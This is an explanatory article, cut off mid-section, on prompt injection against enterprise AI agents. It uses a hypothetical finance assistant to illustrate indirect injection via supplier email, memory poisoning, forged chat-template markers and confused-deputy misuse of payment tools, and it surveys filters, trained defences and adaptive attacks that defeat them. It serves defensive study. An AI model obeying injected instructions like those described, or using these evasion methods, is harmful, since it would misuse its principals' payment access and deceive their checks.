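# Prompt injection in enterprise systems: why filtering the text is not enough

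## What is prompt injection, and what are the text, token and state layers?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give them. The term dates from 2022. In August 2026, security practitioners ranked prompt injection the leading risk to language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP conceded that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents. Its explanation is that companies work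 hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but recorded incidents would also be few if practitioners overrated the danger. Criminals do seem to think injection is worth pursuing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that they were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, which are models that can operate other software.

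Many companies' first defence is a prompt filter, which is a rule, classifier or second model that inspects text entering or leaving the language model and blocks or cleans whatever looks hostile. Such a filter checks wording, and whether that is the right thing to check depends on what happens between when a message arrives and when the company takes an action.

### Models, agents and two kinds of injection

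A large language model takes in a sequence of text and predicts what should follow, one small unit, or token, at a time. The text it predicts from is called its context. In a workplace chat product, the context starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company running the product writes and the user normally never sees. The rest is the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence, and the company has no separate channel for its instructions.

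A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a database lookup. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that works this way, often over many rounds and without a person approving each one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

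In direct prompt injection, the user types the offending instruction. According to the summary in IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* (2024), the US standards institute NIST defines this as a user entering a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions. People used it early on to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more serious scenario, in which an insider asks a software-patching agent to install an update and, in the same message, to delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing in the system checks whether that user may request it.

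An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, anyone who can get text into that material can address the model. The text could be on a web page that a search returns, in an email that the model processes automatically, or in a snippet that a careless user pastes into the chat. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat, on code-completion engines and on their own test applications built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the prompt as trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and the data as untrusted because it comes from a retrieved document,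 a tool's reply or a website.

Indirect injection is usually the greater worry for a company, because anyone can send it an email, whereas a user who injects directly has an account and a name.

The rest of the argument uses the example of a hypothetical company whose finance team has an AI agent as an accounts assistant. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up invoices in the company's records, saves preferences for later use, and drafts payments, which a clerk then releases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Preparing payments is hard to reconcile with that advice, but it is also the sort of routine office work that people most want to hand over.

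### One harmless email, step by step

On Monday a supplier called Hallam Paper emails invoice 4471, for £1,840, and asks the company to send remittance advice (the notice that a payment is on its way) to a new mailbox from now on. Hallam is a real supplier and means no harm. A clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's supplier mail.

The email arrives as characters: a sender line, a subject, a body, an attachment and, very often, a second copy of the body in web formatting. A small program strips out the formatting and passes on the rest. The text layer is the characters that people read, logs record and most filters check. Anyone who knows the address can write to it. The mail gateway, the prompt filter and the clerk can all inspect this layer, but they do not necessarily inspect the same characters. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected the Bing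 sidebar even when they were invisible to the person looking at the page, and a formatted email can hide instructions in the same way. The text on the screen can therefore differ from the extracted text before the model is involved.

Next the software assembles the model's input using the chat template, a fixed format that joins system, user, assistant and tool messages into one sequence, with markers to show where each begins and whose it is. The company's developers write the system prompt, the clerk writes the user message, and Hallam's email goes into the slot for a tool result because the assistant fetched it with a tool. Only the template code should be able to write the markers, but a sender who forges one can make an email look like a message from someone else. A company that runs its own model can log and inspect the finished sequence, but one that rents a model over the internet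 usually submits the messages separately and can't see the sequence the provider builds from them.

The tokenizer, a program matched to the model, then cuts the sequence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. A common word such as "invoice" may become one token, while a rarer word or a long reference number may become several. The resulting list of numbers is the token layer, which is the model's input. Hallam can influence the list only by choosing characters, because the company or its provider runs the tokenizer. Whoever runs it can also inspect its output, but a text filter won't do so unless someone builds it to.

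The model now processes the whole list, with the system prompt, the clerk's request and Hallam's email side by side. According to a 5 May 2026 episode of *Pop Goes the Stack*, a podcast from F5, which sells products for delivering and securing applications, this work has two phases. In prefill, the system converts the prompt into the internal structures that the model needs. In decode, the model produces its reply token by token. The key-value (KV) cache stores the results of prefill so that decode doesn't have to repeat the work. Nobody writes to the cache directly in normal operation, but everyone whose words are in the context affects what it holds. The operator of the hardware could in principle examine the cache, but would find large arrays of numbers rather than sentences.

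The model then produces its output, again as tokens, which the software decodes into text. Only the model writes this output, but its choice of words depends on everything in the context, so Hallam, the clerk and the developers all influence it. The company can inspect the output as easily as it inspects the email, and some filters check it.

The first output in the example is a tool call, a short structured request to look up invoice 4471. The surrounding program checks that the request has the right form and runs the lookup with the company's own credentials. It then adds the returned record to the context for the model to read. If suppliers can fill in a description field on the invoices they submit, they can also inject instructions through this record, without sending an email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that two-way integration lets tools send "potentially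 arbitrary instructions" back to the model. In the example, the record matches the email, so the model issues a second call, which drafts a payment of £1,840 to the bank account on file. The program, the payment system and the clerk can each inspect the draft, and for the first time they can check an amount, a payee and an account number instead of prose.

Last, the assistant saves Hallam Paper's preference for receiving remittance advice at the new mailbox. The saved line is a memory. When the clerk pays Hallam again next month, the software will load that line into a fresh context, which may not include the original email. The model wrote the line at Hallam's request, so a supplier has in effect written to the assistant's long-term storage. An attacker who does the same with a false preference has poisoned the memory. An administrator can open the store and read the line, but it will look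 no different from one the finance director dictated unless the software also recorded where the preference came from.

On Monday, the assistant was right to act on the request in the email. A rule to ignore every instruction in an email would have protected the company but made the assistant useless for this part of its job.

The people who could have inspected each step may also work for different organisations. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up, distinguishes model developers from the deployers who put agents to work and from the suppliers of tools and "harnesses", the software that connects model and tools. It assigns developers continuing work on injection and memory poisoning, and deployers the job of restricting access, validating inputs and outputs, and keeping audit logs.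 In the accounts example, the deployer is the finance team's employer. It may have a complete record of its emails and payments but no view of the tokens in between. How much it can reconstruct afterwards depends on what it chose to record. F5's episode of 28 April 2026 recommended logging every step an agent takes, along with the prompts, the tool calls and the identity of the model.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

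Security engineers who first encounter prompt injection tend to recognise an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. For years, many websites built their SQL commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could alter the command, and so read or change the whole database. SQL injection has a well-known fix, so it is natural to hope for a similar one for prompt injection.

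*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, argued against that hope. Its author is David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and, as The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* (2025) explained, withholds most of its staff's surnames. David C bases his argument on how parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. A program sends the database a command with a gap in it ("find the invoice numbered ___") and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database engine treats that text as a value and can never interpret it as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. The engine can enforce this because it executes commands but only stores or compares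 values.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text so far, and it processes a sentence from the system prompt in the same way as a sentence from Hallam's email. Engineers can mark the email as data, train the model to prioritize the system prompt, or try to detect injections before they reach the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not contain them.

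The chat template puts the email in its own slot, much as a parameterised query does with user input, but the markers around that slot are themselves tokens in the sequence. A database engine's code enforces the slot's boundary, whereas training only makes a model likely to follow it, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that makes the model fail.

David C writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. His claim concerns current models and is a forecast from how they work, not a proof that no future model could reliably keep instructions and data apart. The forecast has held up so far. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026. Unlike a value in a database query, which never needs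 to act as a command, Hallam's email does need to change what the accounts assistant does, within limits. So even a model that could tell perfectly which sentences came from the company and which from a supplier would still need some rule about which supplier requests to grant.

David C instead borrows the idea of a confused deputy from computer security. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges gets to use its own privileges on their behalf. The accounts assistant fits this description closely, because it reads what Hallam Paper writes and can open the company's payment system, which Hallam cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the same term for a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to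 alter contracts and approve payments. This sets off no alerts because every action appears in the audit log as the work of a trusted agent.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which no such fix will make safe. He therefore argues that a company should assume some injections will succeed, and judge the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the company cannot tolerate that damage, the task may not suit a language model. The NCSC still takes this approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes interim advice from August 2026 that relies on isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, with formal guidance still to come.

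David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the weakness. Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government were among those that lost data. He fears that companies are again leaving the defences until later as they build language models into their applications.

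### Text, token and state

If the model cannot be relied on to separate instructions from data, a company needs to know where else to look for attacks. One answer divides the system into text, token and state layers. It comes from *Why Prompt Filters Fail Against LLM Attacks*, an episode of Pop Goes the Stack that F5 released on 14 April 2026. Joel Moses, a distinguished engineer at F5, discussed two research papers on attacks against tokenizers with Elijah Zupancic, the chief architect of F5's NGINX web-server software, and the host, Lori MacVittie. Moses said he had first thought of these systems as having two brains, one at the level of text and one at the level of execution, where the model works on tokens. Zupancic had then pointed out a third, state. Moses said that a company that guards only one of the three leaves an attacker free to go after the other two.

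The two men talk a good deal about text and tokens but very little about state, a term neither defines. They suggest limiting the languages a model accepts, inspecting token sequences, cryptographically signing trusted token streams and making automated querying harder. These defences protect the text and token layers or slow an attacker's experiments, but none would detect a false preference in the accounts assistant's memory.

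State here means whatever a system carries forward from one moment to the next. It includes the current context, which lasts as long as the conversation or task, and the cached computations behind that context. F5's episode on the KV cache describes operators moving these computations from the processor's own memory to ordinary disks and network storage so that a later request can reuse them. State also includes saved memories, such as Hallam's mailbox, which last until someone deletes them, and stored documents that the assistant may retrieve, such as old emails, invoices and supplier contracts. An instruction can enter any of these and take effect long after the filter examined the original message.

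Text and tokens are two forms of the same content at the same moment, and the tokenizer converts one into the other. State concerns time, and its contents are themselves stored as text, tokens or numbers computed from tokens. The layers therefore overlap, but this does little harm when they are used to organise a threat model, which is a systematic account of who might attack a system, how and for what purpose. For each layer, a company can ask what an outsider can put there and whether anything checks it.

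The division into text, token and state layers is a way of thinking, not an established standard, and a supplier might well not understand an auditor who asked for its "token-layer controls". The OWASP list, as described in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), is organised by type of risk and includes prompt injection, data and model poisoning, hidden context exposure and improper output handling. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

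The three-part scheme also leaves out actions, which for most companies are the route that matters most in the end. When the accounts assistant drafts a payment, the draft is an event in another system, and inspecting text, tokens or memory can't undo its consequences. OWASP calls this category excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or independence than the task requires, and practitioners moved it from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. Zupancic came close to the point in his closing remarks, when he said that a model may produce arbitrary output however carefully one restricts the input, and that companies need constraints on the output. Another *Pop Goes the Stack* episode discusses controlled tool use and fixed policy engines directly, so F5 has considered actions even though the scheme omits them. Attackers also use more than one route. In *AI agent security*, Constantin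 (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July, with targets ranging from a browser assistant to an agent's memory.

### Do models see words?

MacVittie opened the April episode by saying that a model processes tokens, not words. Moses ended it similarly, saying that a model executes token streams rather than sentences, and that security that cannot inspect the token stream is already downstream of an attack. They describe how a model works correctly, but overstate how well this explains prompt injection.

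Tokens represent text as numbers, which can normally be converted back into the same characters. In Zupancic's example, a tokenizer can split "penguin" into "P" and "enguin" or into "Peng" and "uin". The numbers differ, and a model may respond differently to each pair because one split was far more common in its training data, but both pairs still spell "penguin". Some tokenizers clean up spacing or unusual characters first, so the conversion back is not always exact. For an ordinary business email, it is close enough that the filter and the model have the same words to work with.

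The speakers later narrowed the claim. Zupancic observed that most applications do their own tokenizing, so an outsider cannot submit an odd split directly. Moses said that the attack that re-divides unchanged text works only on open models whose internal scores the attacker can examine. He thought the other attack, which does not need this access, was considerably harder because it takes many trial prompts. These weaknesses are real and matter most where a filter and the model behind it divide the same text differently, but they do not account for most of the problem.

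Most of the problem comes from plain language. Greshake and colleagues stressed that injection requires less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems because attackers can use ordinary sentences. David C objects to filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword a request. A filter that could read the token stream perfectly would still have this problem.

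Suppose an impostor emails the accounts assistant on Tuesday, in polite English with no unusual characters, and asks it to replace the bank account on file for Hallam Paper. The clerk's screen, the filter's text and the model's tokens all contain the same message. It reads much like Monday's request about the mailbox. The requests differ in who sent them and in whether a supplier may make the change by email, and the assistant cannot determine either from the wording.

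## How much do prompt filters and model training stop?

A prompt filter can find little to flag in the impostor's email, because a real supplier might have written the same words. Many injections are cruder, and a company can defend against them by detecting hostile text and blocking, removing or labelling it, or by using a model trained to resist it. These defences often stop nearly every attack in published tests, but most of those tests use a fixed list of attacks. The defences do much worse when the attacker can study them and try again.

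### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filter compares each message with a list of phrases from earlier attacks and blocks any message that matches. It takes almost no computing power, and an administrator can see exactly why it blocked a message. But it catches only what somebody thought to list, as David C objected. The finance team could write a rule that held back every email mentioning new bank details, which would stop the impostor but also genuine suppliers who had changed banks. A company might well accept that, but the rule would screen for payment changes rather than detect injections.

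A trained classifier replaces the list with a small model. Its developers gather ordinary prompts and known attacks, label them, and train the model to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new message a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which its software blocks the message. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. A classifier can recognise some rewordings that no pattern would match, but it learns from past attacks and can still miss many. In *TokenBreak*, a study of how altered text evades classifiers, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested each of three injection classifiers on 1,000 prompts from a game about attacking a chatbot. The classifiers caught 62%, 59% and 36% of the prompts. Altering the caught prompts then got 2%, 12% and 0% of them past the same classifiers, so ordinary misses were the larger weakness.

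Some companies use a second language model as a judge, which checks the incoming message or the main model's draft reply for signs of an attack. The judge can consider what a message means, so it doesn't need a list of phrases. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that the judge has to assess messages quickly, so companies pick a fast model, which is usually less capable. An attacker can then write an instruction that the main model can decipher but the judge can't.

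The gap can appear in ordinary emails. When an email from Hallam Paper refers to "the terms we agreed in March", the accounts assistant can look up those terms and act on them. A small filter that reads only the email cannot tell what Hallam is asking for. A judge as capable as the main model, with access to the same records, would understand the request, but it would make every task slower and more expensive. It would also still be a language model reading text that an outsider wrote. Red Hat asks why someone who can trick the main model could not also trick the model guarding it. One answer is that the attacker has to trick both with the same message, which ought to be harder, though it would take experiments to measure how much.

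### Cleaning and marking untrusted text

If a filter blocks a whole email because of one suspicious sentence, an honest invoice in the same email goes unpaid. A cleaning filter removes the suspicious part and passes on the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* describes a small model that takes the user's instruction and the untrusted data, and returns the data without the injected instructions. Its developers observed that injections rely on imperative sentences, which are easy to recognise, but deleting all of them would also remove harmless ones, such as the items in a to-do list. They therefore trained the filter on examples of clean and contaminated text, each paired with the correct output, so that it would learn to delete only the imperatives unrelated to the user's task.

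Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction, from over 40% to 2.2%. The protected models lost about 1% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. These are good results for a filter that a company can put in front of any model, including one it rents. However, the developers did not test attacks that use a computer search to optimise the wording, and they accept that the most advanced of these break every existing defence. Accounts work is also hard to protect, because the clerk's instruction to deal with the morning's supplier mail covers updating a supplier's details. A filter that keeps whatever is relevant to the task would probably keep the impostor's request.

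Marking keeps the untrusted text in the prompt and labels it. Spotlighting puts delimiters around that text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A developer can adopt either method by editing the prompt. In the DataFilter experiments, sandwiching still let through 22.8% of attacks, about ten times as many as DataFilter did. Marking depends on the model continuing to follow its original instructions while it reads text that an attacker wrote to override them.

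### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers can try to make a model more resistant through instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches it to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when they conflict. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks a retrieved document or a tool's reply. Red Hat reports gains of 10% to 63% over an untrained baseline, depending on the benchmark, with success rates from about 72% to 95%. Red Hat considers even one failure in twenty too many. The commercial models of 2026 have scored well above 95% on their developers' own tests.

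Other researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that a model converts tokens into before processing them. Instructional segment embedding uses these vectors to label each piece of text as a system instruction, a user instruction, data or output. Red Hat reports improvements of 15% to 18% for it. A newer technique, ASIDE, applies one fixed rotation to the vectors of all data tokens, so the same word has a different vector when it arrives as data. The application decides which text to rotate, so the model doesn't have to guess. ASIDE needs extra fine-tuning, and Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect.

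Red Hat also objects that the model's developer fixes the hierarchy during training, whereas the people who design a company's system are the ones who know how far to trust each source. For example, Hallam's genuine email and the impostor's email both reach the accounts assistant's model as results from the same mail tool. Because the training ranks text by channel, both emails have the same rank, even though the finance team needs to distinguish between senders.

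A more direct approach is to train a model against attacks. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for each successful injection and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so the defenders couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's injections in training GPT‑5.6 and found no loss of general ability.

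On a replica of an earlier injection contest, GPT‑Red succeeded against the older GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also got a live agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to mark down an expensive item, order new stock for sale at a loss and cancel another customer's order. Its direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained Sol against GPT‑Red, the same attacker used in the test.

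A company that rents its model can't do this kind of training and depends on the model's developer for it. In 2025, the DataFilter paper found no major provider offering a model secured in this way. That has changed, and for many companies a newer model may now protect better against injection than a filter in front of an old one.

### What happens when the attacker can adapt

In a fixed test, researchers run a stored list of attacks against a defence and count how many succeed. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and revises each attempt in response to it. A fixed test can overstate how well a defence works, because the developer may have unintentionally fitted it to the listed attacks.

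Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences. They attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden material out of a model. They used three automated methods, which all propose an attempt, score the result and revise. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. They assumed that the attacker understood the defence and had plenty of computing power. This is the usual assumption in security, because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail without warning.

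Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to keep instructions and data apart, it rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which is also based on training, failed in every case the researchers tried. Three detectors, Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, each let through more than 90% of the attacks, while PIGuard, the best detector, let through 71%.

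Two defences relied on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test task alongside the suspect text and checks whether the model still completes the task. The researchers got past it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew about it, so secrecy helped only a little.

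The detectors failed partly because many of the successful injections read like routine notes about office procedure. A detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a good deal of legitimate text. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues' attacks fooled a model and its judge at the same time, despite the hope that attackers would struggle to do so.

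These percentages are for a well-equipped attacker. The automated search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing a finance department wouldn't have. The rates also can't be compared across defences, because the researchers used each defence's own test. The people in the competition succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. But a scenario counted as a success if any one person got through, so this doesn't mean that a typical person would succeed.

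Newer defences have run into the same problem. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a defence that puts delimiters around the user's message and adds a safety reminder after it. The model then rereads its own answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's text there to influence the check. They tested this against jailbreaks on two small open models, using 300 harmful requests. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed list of prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time, while an automated attacker allowed up to ten attempts at each request succeeded on 45.0%. Without any defence, the rates were 34.0% and 74.3%. The layered defence still helped against the automated attacker, but the fixed test had greatly overstated how well it worked.

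In a smaller trial, Bayoumi and colleagues also hid the model's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against the layered defence, so its advantage came mostly from having more attempts and less from learning what had gone wrong. This suggests that a company isn't safe just because an outsider sending emails can't see the assistant's response. But the trial tested jailbreaks of small models, and the numbers may be quite different for indirect injection of a large commercial model.

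Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier as a gate, so that only suspicious requests went through the extra steps. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then removed the gate and applied the defence to every request, which raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless requests in that test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary office users would probably meet fewer refusals.

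The gap was even wider for a commercial product, Auto Mode, the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm's fixed test of Auto Mode recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher who then targeted Auto Mode succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. Heaton objects that such scores usually support a much narrower claim than buyers assume, though he does not accuse the firm of dishonesty.

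### How current models score

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses automated tests from the GPT‑Red project. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's later figures for another model in the same family.

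The technology news site The Decoder reported two tests of Claude Opus 5, whose results Anthropic published in its *System Card* (2026) in July. Anthropic ran one on agents that use a web browser. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the other, a general test that allows an attacker 15 attempts.

PromptArmor, which created the *FrontierBreach* benchmark, sells AI security services and has an interest in showing that the risk is serious. It took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its threat-intelligence team had discovered. It advertises the attacks' high success rate. *FrontierBreach* is still useful because it tests models from many developers on the kind of long office task that companies want agents to do.

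| Test | Attack success rate | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect injections (OpenAI; Cross) | GPT-6 Astra 0.21%; GPT-6 Sol 2.87% | One attacker's chance of success over many attempts; attackers unlike those OpenAI trains against |
| Anthropic's browser test (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5: none in 129 scenarios | Agents that work outside a browser |
| Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 2.0%; Claude Mythos 5 2.6%; Claude Fable 5 2.8%; Claude Opus 4.8 5.5% | Attackers who keep going after 15 attempts |
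| FrontierBreach (PromptArmor) | GPT-6 Astra 7.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3%; Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 10.0% each; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%; Gemini 4 Argon 4.3%; Grok 4.7 33.3%; Grok 4.5 91.4% | Models at any setting other than medium effort; a particular company's permissions and checks |

OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that its models resist, and the table shows the share that succeed. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23%. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so it fails almost 14 times as often as Astra if both scores come from the same version of the test. A company that chooses a different model from the same family to save money should look up that model's score.

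Anthropic's result of zero successes in 129 trials is evidence that browser attacks on Opus 5 rarely succeed, but it doesn't prove that they never do. If an attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, a later model, its most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection.

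GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21% of the time on OpenAI's test and 7.6% on PromptArmor's, about 36 times as often. Both figures may be accurate, because the tests used different attacks. OpenAI averaged over attacks that its automated attacker produced, and it had trained Astra to resist attacks of that kind. PromptArmor had a strong incentive to choose attacks that work. Neither set of attacks is a sample of what a finance department will receive, so neither percentage predicts how often the accounts assistant will fail.

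The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the percentages. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about four times as often as against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after its report on GPT‑Red. OpenAI's own tests also showed a large improvement. On PromptArmor's benchmark, Grok 4.5 did far worse than Grok 4.7. Small differences are less meaningful, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points either way for Astra and 4.2 for Fable, and the two ranges overlap, so the benchmark does not show which model is safer.

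### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

The usefulness of a filter's alarms depends on how rare attacks are, not only on the filter's detection rate. Suppose a company's systems read a million emails, documents and tool results, 10 of which are hostile. The company's filter detects 95% of hostile items and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the 10 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless items, so about one alarm in 1,050 will be a real attack.

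Raising the detection rate would hardly help. A filter that caught every attack would add, on average, only half an attack to the 10,000 alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 110 alarms, including 9.5 real attacks, and one person could review them in a day. If the company instead let the filter block items automatically, nobody would have to review the alarms, but at the 1% rate the company would lose 10,000 legitimate items. Buyers who compare filters by detection rate alone therefore overlook the false alarm rate, which matters more. These figures are invented, and a company under a determined attack would see far more than 10 hostile items in a million.

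A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an attacker can easily use a program to write and send many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.21%, Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's test, the chance of at least one success would be 19% with 100 independent attempts and 88% with 1,000.

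In practice, attempts are not independent. A message that has failed once will often fail again, and some tasks are harder to subvert than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that has since been replaced by newer ones. When the model operated software through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate was still 78.6% at the 200th. The simple formula, which assumes independence, overstates the risk from attempts like these. It could understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first.

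The setting mattered as much as the number of attempts. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. In the graphical setting, its safeguards lowered the attack success rate at the 200th attempt only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A single score for a model can hide differences this large, so a company should ask for results from the kind of work it plans to give the model, and for the number of attempts the testers made.

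### What filters are still good for

Filters can still help because most attackers are not research teams. Many will copy an injection that worked elsewhere and send it to thousands of companies, and a filter trained on known attacks is well suited to stopping that. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but still called detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attempts. Red Hat compares them to web application firewalls, which inspect traffic to a website for known attacks. Such a firewall can help protect an application that nobody is able to fix, but it doesn't make the application itself secure.

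Filters also make attacks harder. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 45.0% of the time against the layered defence and 74.3% of the time against an undefended model. A criminal with many targets may move on to an easier one. Filters protect less against someone set on robbing a particular company, who can build a copy of the company's assistant and practise on it in private, much as GPT‑Red practised on a simulated vending machine. The company would then see only the successful message.

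Attackers who practise on the real system leave evidence. A single alarm about one email is probably false, as the earlier calculation showed. Twenty alarms in a morning about emails from the same new address are much less likely to be false, and a security team that groups alarms by sender can block the address before the hundredth attempt. A filter can therefore provide useful alerts even when its individual classifications are unreliable, provided that it records what it flagged and somebody reviews the records.

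For the finance team, a filter on supplier mail and a model with good injection scores are both cheap and worth having. But neither would justify letting the assistant change a supplier's bank details based on an email, because the impostor needs only one message to get through.

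## How can the tokens a model reads differ from the text a filter checked?

A filter on supplier mail checks characters, while the accounts assistant's model reads the numbers that a tokenizer makes from those characters. For the impostor's polite email the difference hardly matters, because both versions carry the same message. It matters more when the filter and the model split the same text into different tokens, because the filter can then miss a word the model reads correctly. An attacker may also be able to feed a model an unusual split of a text, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A tokenizer can also turn part of an email into the token that marks the start of a new message. These problems require different kinds of access to exploit and have different fixes.

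### How a tokenizer splits a word

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its developers start with a vocabulary of single characters and find the pair of neighbouring tokens that appears most often in a large body of text. They merge that pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. To tokenize a new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order, so it always splits a given text the same way. This split is the text's canonical tokenization.

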